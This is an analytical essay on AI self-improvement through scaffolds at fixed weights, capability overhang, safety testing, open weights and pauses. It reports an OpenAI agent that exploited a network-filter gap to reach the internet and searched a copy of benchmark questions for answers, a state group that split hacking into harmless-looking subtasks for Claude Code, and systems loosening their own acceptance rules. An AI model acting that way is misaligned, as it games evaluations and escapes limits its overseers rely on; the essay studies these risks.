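Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two checks. The new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most $K$. Its error rate on $n$ separate validation tasks must also fall by at least $2\varepsilon+\tau$, where

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The measured error of each version could be off by up to $\varepsilon$, so the rule accepts a change only if it lowers the measured error by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\tau$ is an added margin. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. The system can keep reusing the same validation tasks, provided that nobody adjusts the family or the thresholds after seeing the results.

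This guarantee requires either very large improvements or very many tasks. With $K=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and 200 tasks, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.25 if the unstated constant is 1. A change would have to raise the score by more than $2\varepsilon$, or about 50 points, so even the Darwin Gödel Machine's total improvement on SWE-bench would fail the check. Reducing $2\varepsilon$ to 5 points would take about 21,000 tasks. Nobody knows the right $K$ for a coding agent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a usable estimate is hard to find.

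The paper also acknowledges that modern neural networks often do well where such worst-case theory gives no guarantees. The theorem assumes that tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, and the proof that a system would ruin its own learning assumes that its objective rewards extra flexibility for its own sake. The result therefore doesn't predict that current systems will fail, but it does mean that a rising score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee real improvement when nothing limits what the system can become.

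The guarantee also depends on protecting the checks. A system that can edit its own acceptance rule may loosen it, because a looser rule lets more changes through. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by preventing its agents from editing the archive or the selection rule, and Tan and colleagues use a final evaluator that their system can't rewrite. A fixed test becomes more necessary as a system gains the ability to edit more of its own improvement procedure, as Hyperagents can.

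## Whether the gains compound or run out

A system that rewrites its own scaffold can use each improvement while it looks for the next. If improvements make further ones easier to find, a small first gain could lead to very large ones. Otherwise, the system will stop improving once it has found the easy gains.

### A simple model

Suppose that a system improves in rounds. A test score can't measure long-run growth because it stops at 100%, so take capability to be a compute-equivalent gain over the starting system. The first round adds $g$ to the natural logarithm of capability, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the round before. If $r$ is below 1, the total log gain is

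$$g+gr+gr^2+\cdots=\frac{g}{1-r},$$

and the first $n$ rounds supply a share $1-r^n$ of it. With $g = 0.2$, the first round raises capability by about 22%.

| $r$ | Total log gain | Final capability, compared with the start | Rounds needed for 90% of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 times | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 7.4 times | 22 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 55 times | 45 |

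When $r$ is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects on final capability. The systems in the last two rows end at 7.4 and 55 times their starting capability, but after two rounds they would differ by only 1%, which is too little for any realistic test to detect.

At $r = 1$ the gains never shrink, and capability reaches 81 times its starting level after 22 rounds, compared with 1.6 million times at $r = 1.1$. To keep $r$ at 1 or above, each improvement must help the search enough to make up for the loss of the easiest remaining improvement. Large improvements must also still exist. For example, a coding agent that has replaced a terrible editor with a good one can't gain as much from its next editor.

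Fixed weights probably rule out such growth in the long run. For a given budget, the overhang is finite, so $r$ must eventually fall below 1 however high it starts. A system could raise the limit by earning money for more computation, running experiments that supply new information, or writing ordinary programs to do work that its model does badly. But it would still depend on the same model for every judgement it couldn't turn into code. Training a new model is the most promising way past the limit.

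In the model, a system can use up a stock of unused ability without creating more. Giving an accounting agent the company's ledger helps it answer questions but probably doesn't help it find another ledger. By contrast, a better way of testing changes to its own code could help with every later change. The gap on CORE-Bench is evidence only that such a stock exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained more when improved agents wrote the later changes, which is some evidence that using the stock can create more, but far too little to show that $r$ is near 1.

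### Minutes instead of months

An engineer or an agent can change a prompt in minutes. Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), and developers released such models one to two years apart. Testing a new scaffold takes longer than writing it, but the Darwin Gödel Machine still averaged about four hours per version.

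If $r$ is 0.9 and each round takes a day, a system gets 90% of its log gain in about three weeks. If each round takes a three-month training run, the same gain takes five and a half years. A shorter cycle speeds up the improvement but doesn't change the total gain.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether retraining would prevent a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do all AI research and software progress keeps accelerating. It calls the work a rough note and says it has limited confidence in it. It measures acceleration by the number of times software efficiency must double before the pace of progress doubles. Its best guess is five, but it says the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

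Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, which the developer also has to shorten. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the computation, and in half the time if the work can be spread over enough chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters much more in the extreme case where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, because it raises the number to two.

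Forethought also ran a simple simulation of a sudden start, with software already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. Its result without retraining is easy to approximate. If the first doubling takes $T$ months and the pace doubles after every $N$ doublings, then all the doublings together take

$$T\left(1+2^{-1/N}+2^{-2/N}+\cdots\right)=\frac{T}{1-2^{-1/N}}.$$

With $T = 1.1$ and $N = 3$, this is about five months, which matches the simulation. The series has the same form as the one for compounding gains, but here each doubling takes less time than the last while the gain stays the same. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. Forethought acknowledges that real systems would reach some other limit first.

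| Doublings before the pace doubles | Months to "infinity" without retraining | With training runs that start at 30 days | With training runs that start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times longer in the simulation, compared with 20% longer in the first analysis. The first analysis assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while in the simulation the runs are still long when full automation arrives. Retraining would therefore slow an explosion most if automation came as a surprise.

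Forethought says the column without retraining suits improvements such as better prompts, better use of tools and cheaper inference, because they take effect at once. The simulation's five-month figure shows how fast progress would be if these improvements continued forever, but with fixed weights they would probably run out.

### How the gains could reach new weights

A one-time gain at fixed weights could still lead to further gains if the system uses it for AI research. A better scaffold might let agents test more training methods, and the developer could use the best ones to train a new model. That model would have unused abilities of its own, possibly more than the old model had, since AISI found that newer models benefit more from high token limits.

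Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on parts of this process. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using $18,000 of computation. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

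New weights also leave far more room for growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could improve by a factor of between $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ after AI takes over AI research, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold per year. Even the low end of this assumed range is more than 100,000 times the 7.4-fold gain that $r = 0.9$ gives in the simple model, so predictions of an explosion depend mostly on new weights.

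### The case for compounding

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out an early version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They pointed out that a human-level machine would have advantages people lack, such as being able to run faster on more hardware, copy itself and edit its own code. It would have a reason to use these advantages to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The improved machine would then be better at making further improvements.

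Systems with fixed weights already have some of these advantages, since they can start copies of themselves and rewrite their scaffolds. The argument gives good reasons to expect some feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Anthropic bases its case for compounding gains on how AI research works. Breakthroughs are years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Even if people still choose the research directions, each person can direct much more work than before, and Anthropic thinks this alone implies compounding acceleration.

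That last step needs more support. A researcher who gets four times as much done with AI help this year, and still four times as much next year, has received one large gain. For the gains to compound, the help has to keep increasing.

Anthropic offers some evidence that the gains will continue, even in choosing what to do next. It asked Claude models to suggest the next step at 129 points where one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the test used only moments when people had chosen badly, it shows improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic thinks a lack of research judgement, chips or electricity could still stall progress,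 but considers this unlikely.

### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller improvements in performance.

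These are all reasons to expect a low $r$. But Forethought already includes an estimate of diminishing returns in its calculation, and still finds acceleration once AI does all the research, because better AI also adds to the research workforce. The disagreement is about whether diminishing returns outweigh this growth in the workforce, and historical data on human researchers isn't enough to settle it.

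Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects models to become central to AI development without causing a rapid takeoff. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that automated research works best on one narrow measure, while a useful model has to be good at many things. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in later training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without harming other abilities. He also expects competition for money and computing power inside companies to slow progress a little.

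His main objection is that adding more agents helps less and less. Copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas, and they still need supervision. A researcher might manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that work in parallel. If agents speed up a share $q$ of the work by a factor of $k$, the whole job speeds up by

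$$\frac{1}{(1-q)+q/k}.$$

If agents do 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only 5 times faster. But the share that people must do may shrink as models improve, as it already has for writing code. Lambert's argument is strongest if the judgement of the best researchers is unusually hard to automate, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

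### What Anthropic's data show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

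METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that number very uncertain. The figures could exaggerate the change, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. They could also be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

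Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He said the details were removed because they could give other companies "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

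Anthropic has also changed its position. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company put the acceleration below that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models of 15 July may plausibly have crossed it already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version of the August report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet reached the threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner notes that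 the filing does not identify those future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

### Whether a doubled pace means compounding

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that gains compound. A company could double its pace for a year by using up easy improvements, then slow down again. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to suspect stronger feedback.

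Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If efficiency grows at rate $s$ and training compute at rate $c$, capability grows at rate $s+c$. For that rate to double while $c$ stays the same, efficiency must grow at rate $2s+c$, which is $2+c/s$ times its old rate. If $c$ is between $s/2$ and $s$, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

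Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If discoveries depend equally on labour and experiments, Cotra's simple formula makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each. Going 2 to 3 times faster through labour alone then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Several months of fast progress also use up the easiest remaining ideas, so she guesses that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. On this account, even keeping progress at double speed requires more and more help from AI. She says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

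The tenfold figure depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with experiments. In Cotra's formula, where labour has an exponent of 0.5, labour would have to increase 6-fold to make software progress 2.5 times faster. With an exponent of 0.7, it would have to increase less than 4-fold, and with an exponent of 0.3, about 21-fold.

In informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff reported an average productivity gain of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. Making each person faster also doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Taken literally, such a gain would be as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood Research thought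 this very unlikely.

Spending is another possible explanation. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out spending as an explanation, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. If spending explains much of the acceleration, METR's estimate of 80% for AI is probably too high.

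### Shorter tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam's own argument uses data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Google's systems could do research tasks that take a person about nine minutes. OpenAI's figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than in prominent forecasts.

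Part of the difference comes from whose speed determines a task's length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

Naam's figures are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can already do most research alone, but weaker evidence against a doubling of Anthropic's research pace. Anthropic told METR that its research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, not because AI worked autonomously. An assistant that needs checking every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. The data also come from different companies.

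None of the 2026 figures isolates gains at fixed weights.

| Figure | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times faster growth in Anthropic's index | Model weights, training methods, training compute and research tools |
| 12 times higher self-reported productivity | Model weights, scaffolds and working habits |
| Speedup of training code from 3 to 52 times | Mainly model weights, on the same test |
| Growth in the length of tasks done at OpenAI | Model weights, scaffolds and the tasks people choose |

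A company could measure the fixed-weight part by giving some researchers last year's model with this year's tools and comparing their progress with that of colleagues using the newest model. Repeating the comparison as the tools improve would show whether the gains are shrinking from one round to the next.

### Scarce computing power and slow experiments

Computation could limit compounding even if plenty of ideas remain. Suppose a system improves only by using more inference, and each doubling of inference adds the same log gain. To keep $r = 1$, it has to double its inference every round, so after 22 rounds it needs about four million times the original amount. With $r = 0.9$, the amount levels off at about 1,000 times the original, and with $r = 0.5$ at 4 times. Cheaper inference would reduce spending, but to keep spending constant, the price would have to fall as fast as the amount of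 inference grows.

A company needs the same chips to serve customers, run research agents, test new methods and train the next model. When Forethought's simulation includes retraining, half of the computation goes to training, so the time for cumulative research to double rises from about 30 days to 60. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, ten times as much labour with the same experimental compute makes discoveries only about 3.2 times faster. If agents can't replace experiments with careful thought at all, the extra labour might achieve almost nothing.

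Smaller experiments use less computation but can give the wrong answer, as Anthropic found when its agents' method did not transfer cleanly to larger models. Testing a method at full size may take weeks, no matter how many agents are available.

A shortage of good data may also slow progress. Developers now rely on human experts for much of their best training data, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this source will run out once AI is better than people. AI systems would then have to produce better data themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data. This argument is most convincing for subjects where a program can check the answers.

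METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. However, METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how close those limits are.

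## What unused capability means for safety tests, open weights and pauses

A single improvement to the set-up around a model can put its safety test out of date, even if it leads to no further gains. Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before release and choose safeguards to match the result. The weights then stay the same for months, while the prompts, tools and budgets keep changing.

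### How a tested model could become dangerous

The worry is that five things happen in order.

| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| A developer tests a model, judges it to be below a danger threshold and releases it | Yes, routinely |
| The model stays in use with the same weights | Yes |
| Users, attackers or the system itself find a better set-up | Yes for users and attackers; for systems, mainly in research experiments |
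| The model crosses the threshold without a new release | No clear public case |
| Someone does serious harm before the developer notices | Conjecture |

Goemans and colleagues give an example of attackers finding a better set-up. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold on Claude Code and used it to target the computer networks of about 30 organisations, breaking into a few. Anthropic, which discovered the campaign, estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The scaffold gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and the group didn't have to retrain the model. But Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for hacking at the time, so the attack doesn't show that Claude crossed one.

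An OpenAI agent found an unplanned action on 20 September 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, its task was to find information about a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to query other search engines with its own code. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and searched a copy of the test's questions for the answer. It also found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent's weights were still changing in training, but a safety case that depends on a list of possible actions can fail in the same way after the weights are fixed.

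Further testing can also change a model's rating before release. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that GPT-6 Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that the model did meet it. The company says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore applies to the model with those tools and that access, and a test without them could have produced a lower rating.

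### How long a test result lasts

Goemans and colleagues name three ways governance based on model testing can get worse. In an *elicitation failure*, the developer doesn't find an ability that others could bring out. In a *mitigation failure*, the developer finds the ability but can't make it safe. *Overhang cost* is the expected harm from missing an ability, and it rises as models improve. Missing a tenth of a model's abilities might be harmless if the model is weak but harmful if it is strong.

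A simple calculation shows what a safety margin has to cover. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of $T$ and that the developer's best set-up scores $P$. Attackers can add $e$ points today with methods or budgets that the developer didn't try, and new techniques add $g$ points a month. The test result then holds for

$$\frac{T-P-e}{g}$$

months. If $T=60$, $P=45$, $e=5$ and $g=1.5$, that is nearly seven months. If $e$ is 10, it is just over three.

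The developer doesn't know $e$ or $g$, but can estimate part of them. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the score by about the same amount. If that amount is two points, an attacker who uses 16 times as many tokens as the tester gains about eight points. Goemans and colleagues therefore think forecasting is most promising for inference. Gains from scaffolds are harder to predict, though developers can study how much past scaffolds helped.

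A developer could also test its forecasts on older models by comparing each model's score at release with the best score anyone got from it a year later. Goemans and colleagues want more research on this difference and suggest developers watch public leaderboards, GitHub and social media for new techniques.

### What developers' rules say about later gains

The early safety frameworks dealt with this problem by scheduling tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy required them after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also set a safety buffer of six times the effective compute. That buffer now looks small, because a single enhancement could use up nearly all of it. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold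 increase in training compute on a favourable test.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced the three months with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in elicitation. The company measured these in calendar time because it had no better measure. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A report on a fixed schedule can show the effect of a new scaffold even if no new model has come out, provided that someone reruns the tests with it.

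The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tells evaluators to use the best available scaffolds to approximate what an adversary could get out of a model. It calls for a new assessment when a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model makes the old one inapplicable. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding major features, which are all OpenAI's own decisions. They don't include someone outside the company publishing a new scaffold.

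Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning tests, which set off an alert before a model reaches a critical capability level, leaving a buffer until the next round of tests. The framework's third edition, from September 2025, requires another assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If the company takes "version" to mean new weights, a better scaffold for the old weights wouldn't trigger that assessment.

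The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals most directly with later gains. Its safety chapter requires a margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think its safety justification no longer holds, for example because the model has access to more tools or more inference compute. They must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

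But the code's duties fall on whoever provides the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is only indicative, but a scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder could add more capability than many fine-tuning projects do without taking on any of these duties.

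None of these rules quantifies how much a model might improve between tests. In the invented example above, a six-month interval is safe if $e$ is 5 but not if it is 10, and nobody has shown which value is closer to the truth for hacking or biology.

### Rules for systems, organisations, agents and clouds

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models, but to add rules at four other levels.

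| Level | What the rules would cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| System | Companies whose products are much more capable than the model inside them would test those products and add safeguards | Finding these companies among a very large number of builders |
| Entity | Organisations would need safety staff, internal reporting and extra review before deploying a new scaffold or longer reasoning | Box-ticking, and requirements that favour established companies |
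| Agent | Agents would have limited access, unique IDs and standard ways of communicating, and evaluators would test them in groups | Groups of agents can fail in ways that tests of one model don't reveal |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing power would check customers' identities and watch for signs of misuse | Privacy law, confidential workloads and cost |

The proposals for cloud companies depend on combining weak signals. A sudden rise in inference compute could mean that someone is searching code for flaws to exploit, or that a business has become busier. Automatic filters that flag dangerous content also make mistakes. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the two signals together could justify looking at selected logs, unless the activity fits what a verified customer normally does. They admit that nobody has studied in depth whether this is legal or affordable.

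They also recommend preparing society for attacks that get through. If an AI system helps someone design a dangerous virus, the person still needs the DNA, so a company that makes DNA to order can screen requests. Screening works the same way whichever model or scaffold the person used.

Critics could reply that the base model still limits what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Claude Code's failure to help Claude Opus 4.1 also supports the objection. Goemans and colleagues answer that as ordinary models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if the most capable systems still need the best models. That answer seems right, though it assumes that the ability needed to cause harm stays the same, and better defences would raise it.

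The other objection is that these measures are premature or can't work, and would spread limited resources too thinly. Goemans and colleagues say governments should prepare before testing alone has clearly failed. This is a good reason to study all four levels, but a weaker reason to impose them. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, and rules for system builders would move some responsibility from model developers to other companies. But they say explicitly that the new rules should add to model testing rather than replace it.

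### Open weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can still respond to a capability discovered after release by adding a filter, limiting the number of attempts or withdrawing the model. Anthropic, for example, banned the accounts behind the 2025 hacking campaign. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can keep copies that nobody can recall.

An open model's safety margin therefore has to last as long as the model is worth using, whereas a closed model's only has to last until the next test. If scores rise by 1.5 points a month, a model with a useful life of two years needs a margin of 36 points, plus whatever attackers can already add. Attackers will move to better models when they can get them, and an old open model may then add little to the danger even if its score is still rising.

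Users of open weights can also try things that a company would block on its own service. They can remove refusals by fine-tuning and run as many attempts as they can pay for, with nobody watching. Wallace and colleagues tested some of this on gpt-oss in advance, but only with the techniques of 2025.

Better techniques also narrow the gap between open and closed models. Goemans and colleagues point out that recursive self-aggregation let Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, match o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. They see this kind of catch-up as a governance problem, because current rules work best when the strongest models are closed and developers can control their use.

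Supporters of open weights reply that defenders gain from the same techniques. In 2024, for example, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the maintainers fixed it before it reached an official release. Defenders often have advantages too, such as full access to their own code and permission to test it for as long as they like.

This argument depends on whether attackers and maintainers tend to find the same flaws. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 flaws and its maintainers find and fix 90. If attackers have a 30% chance of finding each of the other ten, independently, they find at least one about 97% of the time. But if both sides use the same scaffold and model, they will tend to find the same flaws. Attackers will then probably miss the ten that the maintainers missed, so going first gives the maintainers a large advantage.

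Defenders lose this advantage if attackers get the technique at the same time and repairs are slow. A hospital may take months to update a machine that an attacker can break into within hours. The developer of a closed model can let defenders use a dangerous ability first, while publishing the weights gives it to everyone at once. The argument is also much weaker in biology, where no software update can make people immune to a new virus.

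### What a pause leaves open

Halting training stops the weights from improving but leaves the inference, data and action gaps open, so a company could still improve its agents by giving them more time, documents and tools. These gains should eventually run out if the weights stay fixed, so a halt still matters a great deal. But the gains could be large before then, as GPT-3.5's gain from the LATS scaffold was.

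This is why the scope of OpenAI's September 2026 pause matters. After its agent reached the internet, the company stopped that training run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS reports that the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap in its network was closed and had done more adversarial testing. OpenAI also decided not to resume training that model, although the reward signal had correctly penalised what it did.

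A pause on tool use closes most of the action gap. It also restricts the data gap, because agents mostly fetch documents through tools. The inference gap stays open, since a model without tools can still think for a long time about whatever is in its prompt. The pause doesn't cover the company's less capable models, and people can keep improving the scaffolds for those models. Pausing evaluations with tools also prevents people from learning how much a model could do with them.

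Only a month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced stronger monitoring and more secure research environments. The September incident is a reason to doubt that a company can rely on restricting a model's tools while continuing to run it.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits and cross them only when they can understand and monitor their models better. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing the limits on perplexity "and other measurements". *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $q_t$ to the $t$-th token of a text with $n$ tokens, then

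$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q_t.$$

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.76 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

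Perplexity describes the base model, so a limit based on it alone would leave all three gaps open. Pachocki acknowledges the most important case, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning and other later training, which changes the weights, so it wasn't all overhang. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may also distort the comparison.

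The "other measurements" could fill this gap, for example with a limit on what the best known set-up can do on a given budget, but Pachocki doesn't say what they would be. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he also gave no figure or start date for the initial limit.

His proposal would work much better for slowing the development of new weights. He thinks that AI systems could make many discoveries about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in a short time, perhaps as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring would be unlikely to keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply directly to those discoveries, while a limit on training compute would miss any that let a company train a better model with the same chips. The condition for moving past the limit could also help when the weights don't change. One milestone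 he suggests is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A better monitor would watch a model at work in any scaffold.

Companies would still have to agree on how to measure. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model can be compared with OpenAI's figures because Microsoft used the same test text and tokens. Most companies use different tokens, so Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead. According to Zvi, Anthropic had not published its figures, and rules on what it may say after its stock-market listing could delay them.

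### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Opponents of pauses often argue that pausing creates a *hardware overhang*. Chipmakers keep working during a pause, so when it ends, companies can train a much larger model than the last one. Suppose training runs normally grow fourfold each year, and the largest possible run still grows threefold each year during a two-year pause. The first run after the pause could then be nine times larger than the last one before it. Without the pause, runs would already have been 16 times larger, so the pause delays the danger, but it also makes the danger arrive more abruptly because developers are used to smaller steps.

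The size of the jump depends on how much companies keep spending on chips while they can't use them for training, although demand for inference might sustain chip production. It also depends on whether research on algorithms continues, and on whether developers can skip to larger models without learning from training runs at intermediate sizes. Governments could reduce the jump by ending the pause gradually, with a cap on training compute that rises each year. The extra time may justify an abrupt ending if researchers use it well, but it may be of little value if they learn mainly from studying the newest models.

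*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post, extends the argument to software. It treats capability as the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that an explosion of AI progress starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If more of the sum comes from spending, less has come from software, so more software improvements remain when the explosion starts. AI researchers could then make those improvements quickly, because they wouldn't have to wait for new factories. On this view, a pause in software research could lead to a faster explosion later.

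Larger training runs make this worse in the model, because the computer that trained a system can run many copies of it as soon as training ends. Tripling the rate at which early spending grows towards its maximum raises the top speed of the explosion from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Without the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The post describes these numbers as illustrative and some of its parameters as arbitrary. It also assumes that the explosion happens, which is the point in dispute. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, accepts that one training run can give many people a new ability at once, but thinks the price of inference matters more than its ratio to the cost of training.

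### Using the gaps up early

The forum post concludes that work on scaffolds could make AI safer. It compares having ten AI researchers in 2029, each needing a huge and expensive scaffold, with having 10,000 cheap ones in 2030. The ten would give people a year to study such systems while there were too few to change the world quickly. The post also suggests that open-source developers help, because most can't afford large training runs and work on software instead.

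People can only defend against abilities they know about, and once one tester makes a technique public, every other tester can use it. If developers don't investigate a model's unused capabilities, an attacker may find them first.

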